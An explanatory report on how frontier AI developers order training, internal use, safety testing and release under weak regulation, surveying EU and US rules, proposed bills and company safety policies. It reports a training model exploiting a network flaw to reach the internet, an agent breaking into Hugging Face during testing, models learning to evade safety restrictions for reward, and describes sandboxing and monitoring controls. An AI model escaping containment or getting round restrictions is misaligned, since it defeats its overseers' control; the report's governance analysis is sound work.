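# How frontier AI developers order capability investment, safety testing and release under weak rules

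## What do AI developers decide between training a model and releasing it?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Between the start of training and public release, it must decide how capable to make the model, when to test it for dangerous abilities, and who gets to use it first. In most countries, the company needs no outside approval for these decisions. Their order matters because a developer can undo only some steps.

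### From pretraining to open weights

Developers first pretrain a model by running an enormous body of text and code through a neural network, which gradually gets better at predicting what comes next. This produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Before pretraining starts, the developer has committed only planning time and whatever it has spent on chips. Once pretraining is under way, the developer can still stop and delete the weights, but it loses the computing time already used. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, in November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then.

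In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A known weakness of this method, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, is that a model can learn to get round a safety restriction if doing so raises its score. A developer can halt a run and return to an earlier saved copy, but it cannot undo what the model has done since then outside its test environment, and models at this stage already write and run programs. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

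After training, or partway through it, the company's own staff start to use the model, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls internal deployment. Staff use the model largely to build AI, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a growing reliance on highly capable models for engineering and research inside the laboratories. At OpenAI, IT之家 reports, employees can connect a model at this stage to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The company can cut off that access quickly, but finding and removing everything the model has left behind is much harder, because its code may by then be part of the company's systems and its work part of the next model's training. The company also cannot take back any data the model has sent outside.

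In a restricted release, a developer gives selected outsiders access to a model, either before a general release or instead of one. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, a limited release in April 2026. The commentator Zvi, in *AI #164*, likened this to Anthropic's release of its Mythos model. A developer that restricts release knows who its users are and can close their accounts, but they keep any answers and programs they have already obtained.

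After general release, any paying or free user can use the model, while the weights stay on the developer's computers or a partner's. The developer now depends on its safeguards, the measures that limit harm from the model: training it to refuse dangerous requests, filters that catch misuse, monitoring, checks on who the users are, and protection of the weights against theft. At this point the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. If it finds a problem, it can tighten the safeguards the same day or withdraw the model. Withdrawal doesn't undo harm already done, and it gets more expensive as customers build products on the model.

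Some developers also publish the model's weights, which is called open-weight release. They cannot undo this, because copies sit on machines they do not control, whose owners can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. Theft has much the same effect, and it can happen as soon as the first copy of the weights is saved. This helps explain why 11 of the 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, include measures to secure the weights.

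Companies differ in where they divide the sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages, each with a main form of protection. During research, the company contains the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it monitors the model closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. During external deployment, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale.

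### Investment, testing and access

At each of these stages, a developer decides how much money, computing power and staff time to put into making models more capable, when and how thoroughly to test them, and who gets access to them. These three decisions can change independently, though news coverage tends to treat them as a single question of whether a company is "slowing down". Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 contain one example of each decision.

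The delay to pretraining was a decision about investment in capability, or at least about its timing. It came with a decision about when to test and use a model. Anthropic plans to try out a 14-day wait between the end of an advanced model's training and the model's first use in research on future models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

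Any one of these steps could have happened without the others. A company that pauses general release can keep training at full speed and give its own researchers its strongest model. The public would see a slowdown while the gap between internal and public models grew. Business Standard relays a claim from Axios, citing unnamed sources, that some unreleased models are already far more capable than public ones. Some gap is to be expected whenever staff use a model before customers do, but outsiders cannot check how large it is. A company can also delay its next training run while selling access to everything it has already built.

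The main choices about testing are when to do it and who does it. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from November 2026, found that most testing stays in-house. Companies increasingly test throughout development instead of relying on one assessment before launch, which gives them a chance to find a weakness while they can still train it out. External evaluators, which are public or private bodies outside the developer, also test models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, observes that these evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces before deployment. They can learn a good deal this way about what a model can do, but very little about what the company's staff are doing with it. GovAI therefore recommends embedded assessments, in which evaluators get access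 to systems, staff and documents much as an employee would.

Developers decide how much access to a model to allow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options and argues that different levels of risk may call for different ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed an influential early version of this idea. If tests show that severe risk is very unlikely, the proposal adds no restrictions of its own. If some uses would threaten public safety and others would not, the developer has to install strong guardrails. If nobody can reduce a model's severe risks with enough confidence, the developer must not deploy it. The scheme works only if developers assess a model before giving access to it, but they have often used models internally before assessing them.

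### What moving a test changes

A hypothetical company finishes training a model on day 0 and plans general release for day 60. Its one test for dangerous cyber abilities takes ten days. The table shows two times the company could run it.

| Day | Test after internal use begins | Test before internal use begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Training ends | Training ends |
| 1 | Staff start using the model, with access to company code and the internet | Testers start work; nobody else uses the model |
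| 10 | Internal use continues | Testers report that the model can break into well-defended computer systems |
| 11 | Internal use continues | Staff start using the model, without internet access and under close monitoring |
| 31 | Testers start work | Internal use continues under restrictions |
| 40 | Testers report that the model can break into well-defended computer systems | Internal use continues under restrictions |
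| 60 | Planned general release | Planned general release |

The test, its length and its result are the same in both columns, and either way the company learns the result in time to call off the release on day 60. Someone who looked only at the public launch would see no difference. But with the late test, staff spend the first forty days giving an open internet connection to a model that can break into other people's computers. If it did so on day 20 during a coding task, the test would come too late to prevent it. The early test lets the company restrict the model before anyone uses it, or keep it switched off. The company loses ten days of internal use, which matters if its models help to build their successors.

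Testing earlier also has a weakness. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so by day 60 the result from day 10 may apply to a version that no longer exists. An early test also doesn't cover safeguards that the company builds later for the public. A developer that wants both kinds of protection has to test twice. Neither column covers events before day 0, such as OpenAI's incident of 20 September.

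Anthropic plans a gap of this sort, lasting 14 days. It is narrower than the gap in the example because it applies only to research on future models, not to every internal use. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, as InfoCom notes. Its value depends on whether testers can finish within two weeks and whether a bad result would keep the model out of use.

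### The staged release of GPT-2

AI developers were deliberately choosing the order of testing and release before any of these companies' current policies existed. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would misuse its text generator, GPT-2, so it released the model in stages. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. OpenAI's report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the time between releases allowed it to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Each release was irreversible because the weights would stay public, so OpenAI tried to keep the early steps small.

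It is unclear whether the staged release prevented any harm. The report found no malicious use of the versions then available, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from that year. That finding is equally consistent with the plan having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous. The article also says that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, and that two graduate students with no background in language modelling had done so by August, which is a reason to doubt that the delay could have held back much. Others had already released larger language models by the time OpenAI published the last version, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other researchers a test case of a complete staged release. Withholding a model delays access to its capabilities only until others can build it, and the same limit applies to every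 later attempt to order capability investment, safety testing and release.

In 2019, OpenAI staged a release by model size. Since then, the leading American developers have mostly kept the weights of their strongest models private, and they now stage releases by who gets access, from staff to selected users to everyone.

### Who has to approve

Many developers have published frontier safety policies, which set out the capabilities they test for and what they must do when a model has them. METR counted 12 companies with such policies in December 2025. Nine of the 12 rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a "High" capability requires safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" one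 also requires them during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Each company applies these policies to itself. At OpenAI, for example, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, its leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

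Weak rules here means rules that let a company train, use or release a model without an outside body's approval. A developer under weak rules may still have to publish documents, report accidents, admit auditors and pay heavy penalties afterwards. But once it has filed the right papers, it can go ahead on its own judgement, whereas a drug maker cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

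By this definition, the United States has weak rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, summarises state laws in California, New York and Illinois as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such duties lead companies to write documents such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices line up with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, EU guidance also calls for companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment, which is a lighter duty than getting permission. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not aim to mandate requirements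 for developers.

Some developers now want stronger rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. WPXI also quotes him on "blocking the training or deployment" of models whose capabilities have outpaced their safeguards, a power that would let a government intervene before a model is released. Several bills in Congress would require evaluation before deployment or create ways to suspend a dangerous system, but in November 2026 the lawyer Tam, in *United States*, found that none had become law.

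## What do laws and agreements require before a release?

Frontier developers have legal duties in Europe and several American states, most of which concern documents. A rule affects the order of testing and release only if it sets a deadline for checking the model or lets someone stop a model that fails. The table covers the main rules and agreements in force in December 2026, plus New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

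| Instrument | What the developer does before release | Who checks | Can anyone block the model? | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Evaluates the model, reduces serious risks and documents both | European Commission | Yes, though no approval is needed first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publishes a safety framework and, by release day, a report on the model | State attorney general | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
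| New York, RAISE Act | Publishes its safety protocols | State oversight office and attorney general | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| CAISI testing agreements | Gives the US government access for tests | CAISI | No | None |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | May offer the US government up to 30 days of early access | National Security Agency and others | No | None |
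| White House Accord | Sets up internal controls and outside audits | The company's own auditor and board | No | None |

### Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, and it can learn this during training. It must then evaluate the model (partly by attacking it as a hostile user would), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which also calls for a safety report to the Commission on each model and normally gives external evaluators 20 business days to do their work.

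Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It doesn't approve models in advance, so the rules are still weak in the sense used here. But a company that sells a model before testing it risks a very large fine and the loss of the European market, and no American law carries comparable penalties.

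The duty to report incidents seems weaker. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty's scope depends on a single definition and is legally uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software library RubyGems, and it has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also publish a report on each new model, but it can do so on the day it releases the model. It sends the state summaries of the risks from internal use about every three months, so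 staff may have used a model for weeks before the state receives one.

SB 53 does affect timing indirectly. The attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, so a promise in that framework to test before internal use becomes enforceable. But the company writes the promise and can change it. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its frontier safety policy. If the compliance framework promises less than the safety policy, the state can enforce only what the compliance framework promises.

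New York's RAISE Act follows the same general approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Anthropic supported both laws as well as SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In California, two measures from 2026 began as proposals: SB 813 for state-recognised private bodies to verify developers' safety work, and AB 1405 for a public register of AI auditors. Neither proposal gave the verifiers or auditors a say over release dates. An audit can still reveal that a company skipped a test, and the risk of being caught may keep some companies honest, but the model may have been on sale for months before the audit reveals the problem.

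### Federal arrangements without legal force

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. CAISI can recommend improvements but cannot veto a release. The administration did not disclose what controls, if any, it expected to impose after a bad result, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

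The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets out a sequence for testing and release. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days therefore count back from the first restricted release, not general release. Because the order says "up to", a single day would satisfy it. R&D World (2026) notes that the window had shrunk from 90 days.

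The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance. It also covers only cyber capability, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. Agencies finished the detailed framework by early August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A group of advocates had called for its release the day before in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Officials did tell companies on 4 August that the framework would cover only closed models, according to a Chinese business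 report, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The framework would therefore not cover open-weight release, the only kind a developer cannot reverse.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. None of the layers sets a deadline for finishing tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while testing very different things. The signatories accepted that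 it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

### Blocking a model without a licensing law

The US government has nonetheless kept models from users. 高 reports that in mid-June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced the company to take two of its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) describes the restrictions as temporary and connects them to a dispute involving the Pentagon. At the end of June, the government got OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved users one at a time.

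In 高's report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this a system of soft compliance. Companies formally take part by choice, but in practice they cannot refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The "No" entries in the table therefore describe formal powers under each instrument, and a developer would be unwise to rely on them. Still, such pressure is a poor way to get testing done early, because a company cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen. In Anthropic's case, the order came after the models were in use. Five Democratic senators complained to the White House that companies needed clear rules instead of shifting instructions.

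### Bills in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier AI rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with Trump in the White House. The proposals differ most in what would allow the government to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | Before release? |
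| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, including during development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident involving a system already on offer | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Yes |
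| Amodei's principles | A qualified agency | Capabilities above a threshold without the required safeguards | Yes, including during training |

The FRONTIER Act would also require independent audits and incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in those areas. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, but Trahan's Republican co-author had not signed on to it.

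The AI Kill Switch Act would impose fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it would apply late, because it counts only incidents outside structured testing, on systems that a company offers to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

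Even a compulsory test can leave the release decision to the developer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Whether models were tested before release would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to meet its deadlines.

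One of the strictest proposals comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals of 30 November would require checks much earlier in development than any law now in force. A company would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and again before using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then examine the model for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. The government could block the model's release, internal use or further training if the risk was unacceptable. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that lists the principles in full, adds that every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as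 banks admit supervisors.

A significantly more capable model could not help build future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, though the agency could extend the wait and safety work would probably be exempt. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would seriously constrain companies, which would sometimes finish a new model before the last one could help with research. One tracker cited by R&D World put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026.

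The last principle, which goes furthest, would have an agency set capability thresholds and matching safeguards. The agency could block a model that crossed a threshold without those safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Johnson (2026) explains in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he prefers blocking models because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that finished its safeguards early could carry on.

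The bill that Anthropic had already circulated in Congress is much narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei's essay asks for a federal minimum that states can exceed. The later essay may reflect a change of mind, but Anthropic has not published legislative text to match it.

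### Incumbents, regulators and China

Critics suspect that rules of this kind would protect the companies that already lead the industry. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this criticism in June, when Amodei made an earlier version of the proposal. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and keep others out. Assessments and audits do have fixed costs, which are a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue similarly, in support of open-weight models, that early restrictions could leave the market to a few closed developers.

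Anthropic replies that only the biggest companies would be covered. Its June framework applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A critic quoted by Hot Air objects that today's frontier models use about a hundred times that much computing power. That is a fair criticism of the computing threshold, but the revenue and spending tests would still exempt most start-ups. A well-funded newcomer, however, would face the full set of duties just as it began to compete.

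Hot Air also doubts that the evaluators would be independent, because of financial and personal ties between Anthropic and the AI safety field. The article asserts Anthropic's control more than it demonstrates it, but any company that picks its own evaluator could face the same conflict of interest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment doesn't affect the evaluators' independence. Government evaluators, which Amodei's plan allows, would avoid this particular problem.

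They would raise another, because somebody then has to trust the government. Le Pogam complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. CAISI's recent history gives him some support. Its director resigned in the summer after three months in the job, and in October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. (The agency has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and Amodei names it as a possible regulator.)

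Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* itself warns against overly broad regulatory power, and its draft bill includes a judge as one way to limit it. But the events of June suggest that officials will intervene whether or not Congress gives them a procedure. A law with published thresholds and a right of appeal could leave them with less discretion than they have now. However, every extra safeguard against the regulator also slows it down, and a court case is a slow way to stop a model that staff are already using.

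The objection about China is harder to answer because American rules would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. A 90-day wait is at least a quarter of that. It would shrink the lead by less than 90 days, since companies could keep doing research with their older models, but nobody has a good estimate of how much less. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to slow China down too, by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. His proposal therefore depends partly on export controls that Congress has yet to pass.

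Others think the plan asks for too little. Casar responded that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Zvi supports the principles but worries that a company could satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously. He argues that nearly all the major developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests achieves little unless a bad result has consequences.

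### Which duties change the order?

In the earlier example, a company's staff start using a model on day 1, and general release is planned for day 60. The company would meet the requirements of California's law with a test that ended on day 59 and a report on day 60, unless its own framework promised something earlier. In this sense, the state laws mostly require paperwork, and the White House Accord sets no deadline.

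In Europe the company would have to evaluate the model and deal with its risks by day 60, before release, or face a fine or withdrawal of the model. The American executive order could have a similar effect on a company that chose to take part. If trusted partners were due to get the model on day 40, the government could have it from day 10. A CAISI agreement also moves testing earlier, by as much as the company allows.

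None of the American arrangements requires a test before day 1, when staff start using the model. Amodei's proposals would require one, along with a risk assessment before training and a wait of two to three months before the model worked on its successor. Until Congress passes something similar, each developer's own policy determines when those early checks happen.

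## At which points do developers' own policies say a model must stop?

In March 2025 METR compared 12 companies' frontier safety policies and found that eight included conditions for halting a public release and seven included conditions for halting development. The table shows five leading developers' policies as they stood in spring 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own.

| Developer | Dangerous capabilities it tracked | Stop before release? | Stop during development? |
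| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deception of its developers | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
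| xAI (draft) | Malicious use, loss of control | No | No |

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger.

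| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
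| AI self-improvement | Is worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The company must have safeguards in place before deploying a High model, but this requirement covers large-scale internal use only in cybersecurity, where the company must first guard against misbehaviour by the model itself. For AI self-improvement, the specific guidelines at this level list only security controls. A model that gave every researcher a capable assistant could therefore start helping to build its successor without triggering a special check on its alignment.

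In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need during development. Until it did, the framework required the company to "halt further development" of any model that reached that level.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards and can ask for stronger ones or suggest narrower access. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without consulting the group. In practice, a missing safeguard stops a model only if the chief executive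 or the board agrees that it is missing.

The policies leave a lot of room for judgement. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI never stated how sure it had to be that its safeguards work. The framework's test is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results and both be following the policy.

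When OpenAI adopted this version, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. The change was smaller than it sounds. METR's quotations from the first framework, published in December 2023, show that the old limit applied to a model's score after OpenAI had added its safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could already pass if the safeguards lowered its score enough.

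### A model close to Critical

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It brought in stricter security controls, started monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent (including in training) and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

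The wording of the 2025 framework makes it debatable whether this complied. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had defined safeguards for the Critical level. The company could reply that failing to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is different from the model crossing it, or that the new controls were the missing safeguards. No outside body had the authority to decide which reading was right.

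eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules less than two weeks later. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, don't include the rewritten rules. On 28 September OpenAI was still describing a framework for safety during training as work in progress. The April 2025 version therefore seems to be the latest public one, although OpenAI may have revised it without listing the change on that page.

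### Three stages and four layers

OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 describes newer practices, which apply at each stage of a model's life and not only when it reaches a capability threshold. The company uses four layers of protection:

- alignment of the model itself
- security and sandboxing, which limit the files, tools and networks it can reach
- blocking safeguards, which judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones
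- monitoring and response, which let staff find and interrupt unusual behaviour

The balance between these layers changes as a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. Before each move, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine some of these decisions, but not all of them.

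During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox with limited permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole network. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. Staff can also order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. In the 20 September incident, monitors detected the problem within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

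Before employees can use a model outside the sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how the new model behaves. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public, whereas the 2025 framework required misuse safeguards only before external deployment.

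Before a public release, the company runs more tests and publishes a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in external evaluators. It reviews the alerts from internal use again in case the model's behaviour has changed. After release, investigators look for misuse that spans several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time can easily miss.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

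The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, had a simpler rule. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic could not put the next set in place before a model needed it, the company would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 2.2 of the policy (2025) describes this rule as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

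The version of the policy in METR's comparison set fairly specific thresholds. One weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science background, assuming they had money and up to a year. A higher one was the ability to substantially help a moderately well-resourced state weapons programme. The policy also created a Responsible Scaling Officer inside the company.

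On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this version with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The decision to pause previously depended on whether the company's safeguards were ready, and it now also depends on the size of its lead.

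Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a greater emphasis on disclosure. It sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and rules for publishing regular Risk Reports and choosing external reviewers. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders may well learn more about a missing safeguard under this system, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of it.

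*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, disputes that the company's old pledge was ever truly binding. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the company broke its word. But it also means that the pledge was always weaker than many people believed, especially under competition, which it was supposed to withstand.

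In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic stated more clearly that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the early 2025 version of its policy, one set covered misuse by people and another covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. The company committed to halting deployment or development if its safeguards were not good enough.

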